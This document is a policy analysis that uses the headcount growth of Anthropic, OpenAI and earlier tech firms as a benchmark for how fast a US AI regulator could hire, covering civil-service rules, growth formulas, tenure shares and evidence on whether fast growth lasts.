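# Private-sector hypergrowth as a benchmark for how fast an AI regulator can grow

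## Why regulators are compared with fast-growing companies

An AI regulator is a public agency with the legal power to test the systems of companies that develop artificial intelligence, inspect their work, write binding rules and penalise breaches. The United States has no such agency, but its Commerce Department has a small testing centre called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader.

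An AI regulator would oversee the frontier AI laboratories, which develop the most capable general models and include OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of them have doubled or nearly tripled their staff in a single year, so people who want to regulate them ask whether a public agency could grow at a similar speed. Regulators and laboratories also recruit from the same pool. Representative Sara Jacobs, who has a bill on federal AI hiring, complained in remarks carried by ArcaMax that the private sector "can hire faster and pay more".

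Business writers use "hypergrowth" to mean very rapid expansion, but they disagree about where it begins. A common threshold is growth of 40 percent a year, usually of revenue. A stricter definition, applied to headcount (the number of employees on a given date, excluding contractors), requires at least doubling each year. An agency of 100 people would have 196 after two years of 40 percent growth, 400 if it doubled each year and 900 if it tripled.

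### The time that a slowdown would buy

Interest in what an agency can do in 12 to 24 months comes from proposals to slow AI development. In the September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that slowing down might give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Although he was not writing about the growth of government, he also called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace them, which would require regulators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes this in an attack on the plan. In a follow-up essay of 30 November, he asked Congress to impose a waiting period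 of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor. A "qualified agency" could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay.

Others expect the state to make use of a pause. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, told AP for *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that a pause would give Congress time to write good law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what happens if AI research speeds itself up, argues more generally that slower progress gives institutions more time to react thoughtfully. The idea goes back at least to *Policymaking In The Pause*, a set of recommendations from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called for a pause in 2023. These arguments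 all rest on an assumption about how much a government can build in the time available.

A regulator may also have little time to grow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on rules for pacing a laboratory, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader alone stopped frontier AI development, the rival would need about a year to catch up. On these estimates, the leader could slow down for twenty-four months without losing its lead only if the slowdown were milder or the rival slowed as well.

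Legislation could use up part of that time. Amodei estimated in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that Congress can take several years to act. The president would also probably veto a strong AI bill, so Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, proposes funding CAISSI through spending bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign. He expects CAISSI to become the home of US AI regulation. If he is right, the agency will grow from a very small base.

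### What the staff would do

Most proposals include testing. Amodei wants a qualified third party to test every model above a certain computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Such testing needs machine-learning engineers, biologists and security specialists, some with clearance to see classified material.

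The number of testers would matter under a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the company could go ahead, so an understaffed reviewer would approve models by default. Suppose, for illustration, that one review occupies ten specialists for 30 days. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. If the law had covered them all, three reviews would probably have overlapped at some point, occupying thirty specialists with one company's models.

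How much inspection an agency must do depends on the rule it enforces. One option that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* takes from the AI Futures Project would reserve 70 percent of a company's computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. To enforce it, inspectors would have to see how the company divides up its machines. Another option would make laboratories use models at least nine months old for their own AI research, so inspectors would have to check which model the researchers are running. A cap of 1 percent a month on the existential risk from each company would require much more of assessors, who would have to estimate the risk themselves.

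A regulator also needs people to write and enforce rules. The leading proposals in Congress, as AP lists them, include federal safety standards, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules. Each would need lawyers to draft it, analysts to read what companies send in, and investigators and litigators to pursue companies that don't comply. Sitaraman and Eyre (2023), in a proposal for a federal AI service, pointed out that agencies that police competition, lending or workplace safety already have powers over AI products under existing laws, and need technical staff to work out how those powers apply.

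### How a government agency gets its people

A US agency can generally spend only what Congress appropriates, normally for one year at a time, so a two-year hiring plan depends on at least two budget decisions. When Congress misses its budget deadline, a stopgap law usually holds spending near the previous year's level, which is a serious obstacle for an agency planning to double in size and less of a problem for a stable one.

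The General Schedule, the standard pay scale for federal office staff, sets most of the pay. It has 15 grades, each with ten steps, and supplements for expensive areas. Mahmood's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, compares the scale's 2025 ceiling of $195,200 with median pay of over $500,000 for software engineers in the AI industry. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) traces the pay and classification system to the 1940s, when it was designed for clerical work. At the 2025 ceiling, CAISSI's $10 million would cover 51 salaries and leave almost nothing for benefits, offices or computers.

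Under civil-service law, most permanent posts are in the competitive service, where an agency advertises a job, assesses applicants against fixed criteria, gives preference to military veterans and chooses from the top of the resulting list. But an agency may use direct-hire authority to appoint qualified candidates without the usual ranking and preference rules if the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, finds a severe shortage or a critical need. Mahmood notes that OPM has allowed this for technical AI roles through 2028. Agencies may also fill posts in the excepted service without following the competitive procedure. The US Digital Service, a unit of technologists set up in 2014 to repair government websites, recruited through a branch of the excepted service called Schedule A. Sitaraman and Eyre explain that Schedule A allowed two-year appointments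 with one two-year extension.

The same body of law restricts dismissal. After a probationary period, usually a year, the agency must generally give reasons for dismissing a permanent employee, and the employee can appeal. Mahmood argues that this slows hiring too, because managers are reluctant to make appointments they cannot easily undo.

Britain also requires selection on merit through open competition, but it has no single pay scale. Each ministry sets pay below the senior grades, within annual limits set by central government. The European Union's annual budget fixes the number of permanent and temporary posts as well as the funding. The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, can hire beyond that number by using fixed-term contract agents, who do not count towards it.

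### What makes fast growth possible

Companies' faster growth is usually explained by four enablers, conditions that let an organisation hire and keep people more quickly. Three of these are pay, equity (shares or options that give staff a claim on the company's future value) and hiring discretion (a manager's freedom to choose and dismiss people without a set procedure). An agency has no shares to offer, and it may also ask recruits to give up the ones they own. Mahmood reports that experts hesitate to join government because they would have to sell most of their holdings in technology companies.

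The fourth is tolerance for failure. A company can release an unfinished product, or set up a team that turns out to be a mistake, and correct it later. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends that companies adopt rough AI safety commitments early, notice what goes wrong and revise them, as they do with products. He expects critics to attack the lack of rigour. A regulator that worked this way would face the same critics, as well as courts and congressional committees.

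A fifth enabler, revenue that grows with demand, is often left out of the discussion, perhaps because it is unrelated to personnel rules. A company that gains customers also gains revenue to hire with. If the number of models an agency must review doubles, its appropriation stays the same until Congress votes again. Some public bodies have partial substitutes. 18F, a federal technology team, charged other agencies for its work, and some regulators collect a levy from the firms they supervise. CAISSI has neither source of income, so its budget would remain $10 million even if Congress abolished every hiring rule.

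### Three views of the comparison

The most optimistic view is that agencies could grow like start-ups if the law freed them from their rules. It draws on a wider argument about state capacity, which Pahlka and Greenway (2025) define as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. The law professor Nicholas Bagley blames much of the decline in that ability on a "procedure fetish". *Nick Bagley on why we can’t have nice things*, an interview with Lindsey, covers where he thinks lawyers and judges went wrong in the 1960s and 1970s. Mahmood applies the argument to AI. He would widen the excepted service and let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the ordinary pay and hiring rules. He also points to the US Tech Force, a programme of one- to two-year fellowships, which attracted 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month.

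These are reasons to think that agencies could hire faster than they do. The claim that they could hire as fast as a start-up is much stronger, and the Tech Force does not clearly support it. Moynihan reports in *The Department of Now* that OPM has since cut the programme's initial goal from 1,000 engineers to 500, which he attributes to technologists' reluctance to work for the Trump administration. If he is right, the cut is weak evidence about the effect of hiring rules, though it does show that a programme can attract a lot of interest and still struggle to recruit.

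Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, also holds that the rules protect merit and accountability. Congress began to build the merit system in 1883 to stop politicians from handing out posts to their supporters, and even Mahmood grants that the hiring rules were meant to prevent favouritism. Moynihan adds that many of the technologists whom the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, pushed out of government were easy to remove because they were on short fellowships or still on probation, and so lacked protection. Agencies had hired them that way to get around the slow hiring procedure.

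He would drop some of the forms and ranking lists, and he asks for a law that creates clear, non-partisan routes into government for technical staff. Schulman and Shriver, a former head of OPM, also call for comprehensive civil service reform in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 2* (2026). This camp defends the principle that officials get their jobs on merit and cannot lose them for an unwelcome finding. That principle matters more for a regulator than for a team that repairs websites. CAISSI's director lost his job within days of starting in April 2026, and two former officials told the Associated Press (republished by ABC News) that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, a critic of Amodei's plan, objects that it has pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would control the off switch.

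The remaining view is that headcount is the wrong thing to compare, partly because it doesn't measure experience. The Environmental Protection Agency lost about 4,400 employees, nearly 24 percent of its workforce, between January 2025 and January 2026. Observer's *Don’t Rebuild the EPA We Had. Build the One We Need* (2026) argues that the agency also lost their knowledge and working relationships, which it cannot restore by filling the vacancies. By that standard, a new regulator could meet its hiring target and still be weak.

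The work also need not happen inside the agency. Amodei would accept a "regulatory market", in which private organisations test the models and the government authorises and inspects the testers. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is already paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or twenty times CAISSI's budget.

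Private testers would themselves need oversight. The usual model for private testing is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices US stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that it works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it under nearly a century of law, and that AI has no public body of that kind. Gottheimer doubts that outside testers have the capacity or the clearances to replace government reviewers. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that a company could game almost any risk report that a law might require. Private testers would reduce the number of people a regulator needs, perhaps by a lot, but it would still have to employ some who can recognise a bad report.

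## How fast the frontier AI laboratories have grown

Press reports of company growth cover periods of different lengths, so a reader has to convert them to a common rate before comparing them. Anthropic's staff grew at a faster rate than OpenAI's hiring plan implies. Anthropic grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. CIO&Leader's *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026* describes OpenAI's plan as a ten-fold increase, from about 770 people at the start of 2024 to 8,000 at the end of 2026, a period of three years.

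### The measuring procedure

The conversion takes three numbers: headcount at the start (N0), headcount at the end (N1) and the years between them (t). The annual growth factor, which is headcount at the end of a year divided by headcount at its start, is

g = (N1/N0)^(1/t)

The doubling time, in years, is

t × ln 2 / ln(N1/N0)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. In Anthropic's case N1/N0 is 5.64 and t is 1.75, which gives a growth factor of about 2.7 a year and a doubling time of 0.70 years, or 8.4 months. OpenAI's plan gives a factor of about 2.2 and a doubling time of nearly 11 months. An agency that went from 100 people to 180 in 18 months would have a factor of about 1.5 and would double in 21 months.

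Percentages are easy to confuse with factors. Growth of 170 percent is a factor of 2.7, because the factor includes the original staff. Vague dates are a bigger problem, especially over short periods. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* put Anthropic's staff at 85 at the start of 2023 and 300 late that year. If Anthropic reached 300 at the start of November, its annual growth factor was about 4.5. If it reached 300 at the end of December, the factor was about 3.5. The formulas also give an average for the whole period, and a company may have done most of its hiring in a few months.

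The counts below differ in quality. "Filed" figures come from documents the company submitted to the US securities regulator, and investors can sue over false statements in them. "Reported" figures come from journalists' sources or from people inside the company. "Estimated" figures are approximations from press profiles and investor research.

### Anthropic

The best evidence on any of the laboratories comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) both take the two headcounts used above from this filing.

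IBTimes UK adds that headcount grew by about 170 percent in the year to 30 September 2026, which implies about 1,960 employees a year earlier (5,300 divided by 2.7). Anthropic therefore added about 1,000 employees in the first nine of the 21 months, growing from 940 to about 1,960, and about 3,300 in the next twelve. Headcount grew by an annual factor of about 2.7 in both periods.

Anthropic's headcount grew even faster in 2023, from a much smaller base. Pasricha's figures for that year give a factor of at least 3.5. In November 2024 Dario Amodei said that the company had gone from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed its hiring to maintain quality. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, quotes him as saying that "talent density beats talent mass". The filed figure of 940 for the end of 2024 is consistent with a slowdown,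 but the slowdown cannot have lasted long, because headcount more than doubled in the following nine months.

Journalists' headcounts lagged well behind the real ones. *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (Olson, 2026) gave that figure in early February 2026, about four months after the company had reached it. If Anthropic grew at a steady rate, it had nearly 2,800 employees by then. The organisation chart *Anthropic* (Palazzolo, 2026), last updated on 18 May, put the staff at around 3,000, when steady growth implies almost 3,700.

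| Date | Anthropic headcount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | Reported | Pasricha |
| Late 2023 | 300 | Reported | Pasricha |
| November 2024 | About 950 | Reported (chief executive) | Contrary Research |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | Filed | IBTimes UK |
| 30 September 2025 | About 1,960 | Calculated from the filed growth rate | IBTimes UK |
| February 2026 | Roughly 2,000 | Estimated | Olson |
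| May 2026 | Around 3,000 | Estimated | Palazzolo |
| 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | Filed | EconoTimes |

This lag can distort growth rates calculated from press figures. Combining the December 2024 figure of 940 with Olson's 2,000 gives an annual growth factor of 2.0, when the true factor was about 2.7. Estimates of past headcount can also be too high. Contrary Research gives 1,097 employees for 2025 and calls this a 471 percent increase since 2022, which implies about 190 employees in 2022, more than twice the number Pasricha found at the start of 2023.

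The rate also may not have held since September. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a third of the previous quarter's growth rate. A company whose sales growth slows may well slow its hiring too. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and US rules require listed companies to disclose their headcount every year, so the next firm figure should come in its first annual report.

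### OpenAI and the others

OpenAI is not listed, although it is reportedly considering a listing in 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Its headcounts all come from the press or from people who have worked there. The most useful insider account is *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build its coding agent, Codex. When he joined in May 2024, OpenAI had a little over 1,000 people, and a year later it had over 3,000.

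The latest count is from March 2026. Tetley (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people with direct knowledge, that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year.

| Date | OpenAI headcount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | Roughly 770 | Reported | CIO&Leader |
| May 2024 | A little over 1,000 | Reported (employee) | French-Owen |
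| Late 2024 | More than 1,500 | Reported | CIO&Leader |
| Mid-2025 | Over 3,000 | Reported (employee) | French-Owen |
| March 2026 | About 4,500 | Reported (unnamed sources) | Tetley |
| End of 2026 | About 8,000 | Reported plan | Tetley |

From the start of 2024 to March 2026, OpenAI's headcount grew almost sixfold. That is a factor of 2.2 a year, or a doubling about every ten and a half months. The growth was uneven. Headcount roughly tripled in French-Owen's first year, but over the next ten months it grew by an annualized factor of about 1.6, below the doubling that counts as hypergrowth here. The table also shows headcount doubling in about six months between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI may have hired that fast, or the late-2024 figure may have been out of date when it was printed, as the press counts of Anthropic's staff were.

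To carry out the plan, OpenAI would need to add a net 3,500 people in the 40 weeks after the report, or nearly 90 a week. At that rate, its headcount would grow by a factor of about 2.1 a year, much faster than in the months before the report. No later headcount appears to be public, so it isn't known whether OpenAI is on course. The 8,000 figure is a target, so it isn't evidence of how fast OpenAI has grown.

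Less information is available on the growth of other laboratories. Google DeepMind is hard to compare with OpenAI or Anthropic because Google created it in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research teams. A merger can raise a unit's headcount without any hiring. The same caution applies to an agency that a government forms from existing offices.

### How much of the staff is new

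Fast growth fills an organisation with newcomers, and the growth factor is almost enough to tell how many. Suppose an agency starts the year with N people and a share a of them leave during it. Of the original staff, (1 − a)N remain. Headcount at the end of the year is gN, so the people with at least a year's service make up (1 − a)/g of the total, and everyone else is new:

Share with under a year's service = 1 − (1 − a)/g

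The share of staff who leave in a year is called attrition. The table applies the formula to three levels of it.

| Annual growth factor | 5% attrition | 10% attrition | 20% attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no growth) | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 1.4 | 32% | 36% | 43% |
| 2.0 | 53% | 55% | 60% |
| 2.7 | 65% | 67% | 70% |
| 3.0 | 68% | 70% | 73% |

At Anthropic's annual growth factor of 2.7, about two-thirds of the staff have been there for less than a year. Attrition has little effect on this share, which would be 63 percent even if nobody had left. If that growth and 10 percent annual attrition continued for two years, only one employee in nine would have been there for at least two years.

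Replacing leavers makes up a much larger share of hiring at an organisation that grows slowly than at one that grows fast. If an organisation starts the year with N staff, multiplies its headcount by g and loses a fraction a of its staff, its gross hires (including replacements for leavers) come to at least (g − 1 + a)N. An agency that grows by 20 percent with 10 percent attrition must hire 30 people for every 100 it started with, and a third of them replace leavers. At Anthropic's rate of growth, with the same attrition, replacements would be about 6 percent of hires.

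French-Owen's account allows a rough check of the tenure formula. He wrote that after his first year, in which the staff grew from a little over 1,000 to over 3,000, he was in the top 30 percent by length of service. Those with longer service had joined before him and stayed. If the staff tripled, they would make up 33 percent of it with no attrition and 30 percent with 10 percent attrition. The formula agrees well with his account, but little can be inferred about OpenAI's actual attrition because his headcounts are round numbers. If the company had 1,100 people when he arrived and 3,000 a year later, attrition would have to be 18 percent to give the same result.

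### What broke at OpenAI

French-Owen says that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", including internal communication, reporting lines, hiring and the way the company shipped products. Nearly all the leaders were doing very different jobs from those they had done two or three years before. When he arrived and asked for the next quarter's plan, he learned that there wasn't one, though OpenAI has since begun to make quarterly plans.

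He is most specific about software. The team doing a piece of work usually decided how to do it, without a central committee, and teams often duplicated each other's work. He came across half a dozen libraries (packages of reusable code) for jobs such as managing queues. Three or four prototypes of Codex were in circulation before the company settled on one. The main server program had become a dumping ground for code. Automated checks on new code failed more often than he expected, and the tests could take half an hour to run. He thought these problems could be fixed, and OpenAI was putting a lot of effort into fixing them, but he also thought that very fast growth tends to make such problems worse.

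The same looseness let OpenAI move people quickly. When the Codex team needed experienced engineers to meet its launch date, it asked the managers of ChatGPT for help and got two the next day. About 17 people built Codex in seven weeks, from the first line of code to the launch. French-Owen describes them as a senior group and thinks the project would have failed without them.

This is one engineer's recollection, and he says that teams at OpenAI differed a lot. He left on good terms, which makes his list of faults more credible, and he had already seen another company grow as a co-founder of the software firm Segment. But he doesn't compare OpenAI with a similar company that grew more slowly, so readers can't tell from his account how many of the faults came from growth and how many from a culture that let teams act without permission.

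A regulator could tolerate some of these problems, such as the money wasted on duplicate software. Duplicate rulings would be more serious, because if two teams read the same rule differently, companies would have grounds to challenge both. A regulator would also find it harder than OpenAI did to hire people who already know the work. French-Owen saw many engineers arrive from Meta, where they had run similar systems. Hardly anyone has inspected a frontier AI laboratory, so in a regulator that grew as fast as OpenAI, most of the staff would be learning the job at the same time.

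### Who the new employees are

Many of the laboratories' new staff do work that a regulator doesn't need. OpenAI's planned hires include salespeople, product developers and specialists in "technical ambassadorship", who help business customers use its tools, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the plan to a push to sell to businesses, a market in which OpenAI had been losing customers to Anthropic. CIO&Leader also lists legal and policy staff, who would be closer to a regulator's needs.

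Anthropic has also increased its spending on sales, marketing and distribution, from 10 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 19 percent a year later, Hindustan Times reports. Revenue rose about fourteenfold between the two periods, so this spending went from roughly $120 million to $3.1 billion. Much of that may have gone to the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models, so the figures don't show how many salespeople it employs. The company does intend to hire more salespeople, and the growth plans in its filing include larger enterprise sales operations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

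A change in the mix of staff can make a large difference to the benchmark. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers and engineers were 70 percent of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2024 and 50 percent in September 2026. Their number would have grown from about 660 to 2,650, or by a factor of 2.2 a year, while the whole company grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. A regulator that hires mainly technical staff should compare itself with the lower figure. If the technical share in fact rose, the relevant figure would be higher than 2.7. Using the laboratories as a benchmark for technical hiring would therefore require a breakdown of their staff by job.

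Headcount also leaves out contractors and partner companies' staff. AI developers commonly pay outside suppliers to write and rate training examples for their models. According to Hindustan Times, almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from sales through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, so other companies' sales staff did part of the selling. Anthropic's headcount would also exclude the evaluators it pays Accenture to provide. Government agencies use contractors too, so a fair comparison has to treat contractors the same way for companies and agencies.

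### The small starting base

A small organisation can grow by a high factor while adding few people. Anthropic grew by a factor of 3.5 in 2023 with a net gain of 215 people. In the year to September 2026 it grew by a factor of 2.7, with a net gain of about 3,300 people, or 64 a week. A regulator with 100 employees could also grow by a factor of 2.7 by adding 170 people, fewer than Anthropic gained in an average three weeks of that year.

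The sensible comparison for a new agency is with Anthropic at the beginning of 2023, when it had 85 people. The evidence for that period is the weakest, because it consists of one press report with imprecise dates. The filed figures describe a company that already had 940 employees, including recruiters, managers and payroll staff. A new agency has to hire such staff first or borrow them from a parent department.

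An agency that starts small has fewer people to recruit, but the training load per person is the same for a given growth rate and attrition. The tenure formula depends on those two factors and not on the organisation's size. Whether an agency grows from 100 people to 270 or from 2,000 to 5,400, each original staff member has, on average, at least 1.7 newcomers to train.

### Output per employee

The laboratories' headcount may be the wrong thing to match if the comparison is meant to show whether a regulator could keep up with them. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 1,200 percent (a factor of 13) in the same year that its headcount rose by about 170 percent (a factor of 2.7), so revenue per employee should have risen nearly fivefold. This is consistent with the filed figures for revenue per employee, which EconoTimes gives as $1.4 million for the twelve months to September 2025 and $6.6 million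 for the twelve months to September 2026.

Revenue is a poor measure of what the staff produced, though, because extra computing power can bring in extra revenue with hardly any extra staff. Anthropic sells the use of its models, which run mostly on rented computers. According to EconoTimes, it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. Personnel costs also rose 486 percent over the year, faster than headcount, mostly because of share-based pay.

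Anthropic's figures on programming are closer to a measure of work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the company's models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These numbers come from a document meant to attract investors, and the volume of code is a weak guide to its value because redundant code also adds to the total. Even if the useful increase were a tenth of the reported one, each engineer would be doing the work of four or five from 2024.

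A regulator's workload depends on what the laboratories release and how they use it. Olson reports that Anthropic claimed to have launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026. By September, according to The Tribune, it had over 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 a year. Few of those launches would need a safety review under the proposals now before Congress, most of which concern new models. But if the number of models and incidents grows faster than the laboratories' staff, a regulator that matched their hiring would still fall behind.

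A regulator could close part of the gap by using the same AI tools. Much of the work of testing a model is writing software and reading long records of what the model did, and AI systems can already help with both. An agency that used them well might need far fewer people than a comparison of headcounts suggests. It would first need permission to run them on confidential company data and money for computing power. It would also have to check their work with particular care when the same company made both the model under test and the model doing the testing.

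## How rare such growth is among companies

Anthropic is growing fast, but Amazon grew faster at a similar size in the late 1990s. Amazon and the frontier AI laboratories are famous because they succeeded. Anyone who uses such companies as a yardstick for a new agency also needs to know how many others grew fast for a while and then stalled or closed, and how many never grew at all.

### Google, Amazon and Facebook

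Applied to three earlier technology companies, the growth-factor formula gives these results:

| Company | Period (year-end to year-end) | Headcount | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2001 to 2002 | 284 to 682 | 2.4 |
| Google | 2002 to 2003 | 682 to 1,628 | 2.4 |
| Google | 2003 to 2004 | 1,628 to 3,021 | 1.9 |
| Google | 2004 to 2006 | 3,021 to 10,674 | 1.9 |
| Amazon | 1996 to 1997 | 158 to 614 | 3.9 |
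| Amazon | 1997 to 1998 | 614 to about 2,100 | 3.4 |
| Amazon | 1998 to 1999 | About 2,100 to 7,600 | 3.6 |
| Facebook | 2009 to 2010 | 1,218 to 2,127 | 1.7 |
| Facebook | 2010 to 2011 | 2,127 to 3,200 | 1.5 |
| Facebook | 2011 to 2012 | 3,200 to 4,619 | 1.4 |

Most of these numbers come from the companies' own filings. Google's full-time staff counts for 2001 to 2003 are in its *Form S-1* (2004), filed before it went public. The 2004 count is in its annual report, and the last is in its *10-K for the Fiscal Year Ended December 31, 2006*. The first three Amazon counts are in its *1998 Annual Report* (1999), and the fourth, which includes part-time staff, is from Amazon (2000). Three of the Facebook counts are from the company's filing, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook’s IPO filing, by the numbers* (2012), and the 2012 count is from Broadcasting & Cable's *Zuckerberg*.

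Over each full series, Amazon's headcount doubled about every six months, Google's every eleven or twelve and Facebook's every nineteen. Facebook therefore falls short of hypergrowth in all three years, even though Mark Zuckerberg said it had decided to increase headcount quickly.

Anthropic took 21 months to grow from 940 employees to 5,300. If growth was steady between the counts, Amazon needed about 16 months for the same growth and Google about 30. Facebook started from 1,218 employees and still had not reached 5,300 three years later.

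Amazon's figures are the least relevant to a regulator. In 1999 it opened eight distribution centres, with about four million square feet of space, and by year-end it ran five customer-service centres. Many of the new employees probably packed boxes or answered customers, and a company can train people for those jobs much faster than an agency can train an inspector.

Google is a better comparison because it published a breakdown of its staff. From the end of 2004 to the end of 2006, its research and development staff grew from 1,003 to 3,695, a factor of 1.9 a year. The company as a whole grew at the same rate, so at Google, at least, sales hiring did not inflate the overall rate.

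Google's growth also strained its controls. During the 2002 audit, its auditors told it to restrict employees' access to its advertising system and automate more of its financial processes. Google spent much of 2003 working on this, while its headcount more than doubled again. In the filing, Google didn't attribute the weakness to hiring, but it warned investors that rapid headcount growth was placing heavy demands on management. Loose access controls would do more harm at a regulator that held laboratories' confidential test results.

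The same Amazon filing offers some evidence that such companies are hard to pick in advance. It lists twelve businesses in which Amazon had usually taken a minority stake or the right to buy one. Amazon's managers knew online retail well, yet their choices included Pets.com, which sold pet supplies, and Kozmo.com, which promised delivery within an hour. Both had closed by the middle of 2001. An official looking for a model of fast growth in early 2000 could reasonably have chosen either.

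### What statisticians count as high growth

Official statistics cover all firms, so they avoid the bias towards famous ones, but their threshold for high growth is much lower. Eurostat's *Glossary:High-growth enterprise* (2024) gives two definitions. The stricter one requires average growth of more than 20 percent a year over three years, in either employees or turnover. The other requires growth of more than 10 percent a year in employees over three years, from a base of at least ten people.

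Under the 10 percent definition, a firm with ten employees qualifies if it has fourteen three years later, and Facebook would qualify easily. A firm that also started with ten but doubled every year would have 80, and one that grew at Anthropic's rate would have nearly 200.

Eurostat's *Almost 1 in 10 enterprises in the EU recognised as high-growth companies* (2016) counted around 145,000 firms that met even this threshold in 2014, or 9.2 percent of active EU businesses with at least ten employees. Together they employed over 12 million people, an average of a little more than 80 each. The share is old and changes with the economy, but the proportion of firms that double every year for three years must be far smaller.

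Shares of high-growth firms from different publications are hard to compare. Vértesy, Del Sorbo and Damioli, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, point out that Eurostat and the OECD use different thresholds for high growth. An OECD *Reader's guide* defines "scalers" as firms with 10 to 249 employees that have averaged growth of 10 percent a year over three years in employment or turnover. Because turnover counts, a firm can be a scaler without hiring anybody, so only the definitions based on employees are useful for measuring how quickly organisations can recruit.

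### Whether fast growth lasts

A regulator with a two-year plan needs its growth to continue into the second year, but most fast-growing firms do not keep growing fast for long. Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2015), in *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders*, followed Swedish firms from 1997 to 2008 (432,689 observations in the working-paper version). They found that high-growth firms had declining growth rates in the three years before their spurt, and that the probability of repeating it was "very low". They call such firms one-hit wonders and doubt that policies aimed at them do much good.

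A separate Swedish study, *The dynamics of high-growth firms*, reached a similar result. It came from Tillväxtanalys, the government agency that evaluates growth policy, and used data on all private firms in Sweden between 1999 and 2008. The study tested whether a firm's growth in employees over three years predicted its growth over the next three. The correlation was generally negative, so firms that had grown faster than average tended to grow more slowly than average afterwards.

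Some of that negative correlation may come from the method. The headcount in the middle year ends one period and begins the next. If a firm has unusually many staff on that date, perhaps for a large contract, it will seem to grow quickly in the first period and slowly in the second. Most firms are also small, and a shop that grows from ten employees to fifteen may then have all the staff it needs.

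Both studies describe typical firms, and there are exceptions. Google grew by an average factor of 2.1 a year for five years, and Anthropic has more than doubled every year since the start of 2023. A few companies evidently have something that makes their growth persist, such as a product whose sales keep rising. But one year of fast growth is weak evidence that an organisation is one of them. If a new agency doubled in its first year, its managers would still need a separate reason to expect it to double again in the second.

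### Start-ups that expand early

Growing early may also be dangerous. Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale*, describe a trade-off between two risks. Expanding quickly lowers the risk that competitors will copy a start-up's idea (imitation risk), because they have less time to do so. But it raises the risk of committing money and people to an idea that may turn out to be wrong (commitment risk).

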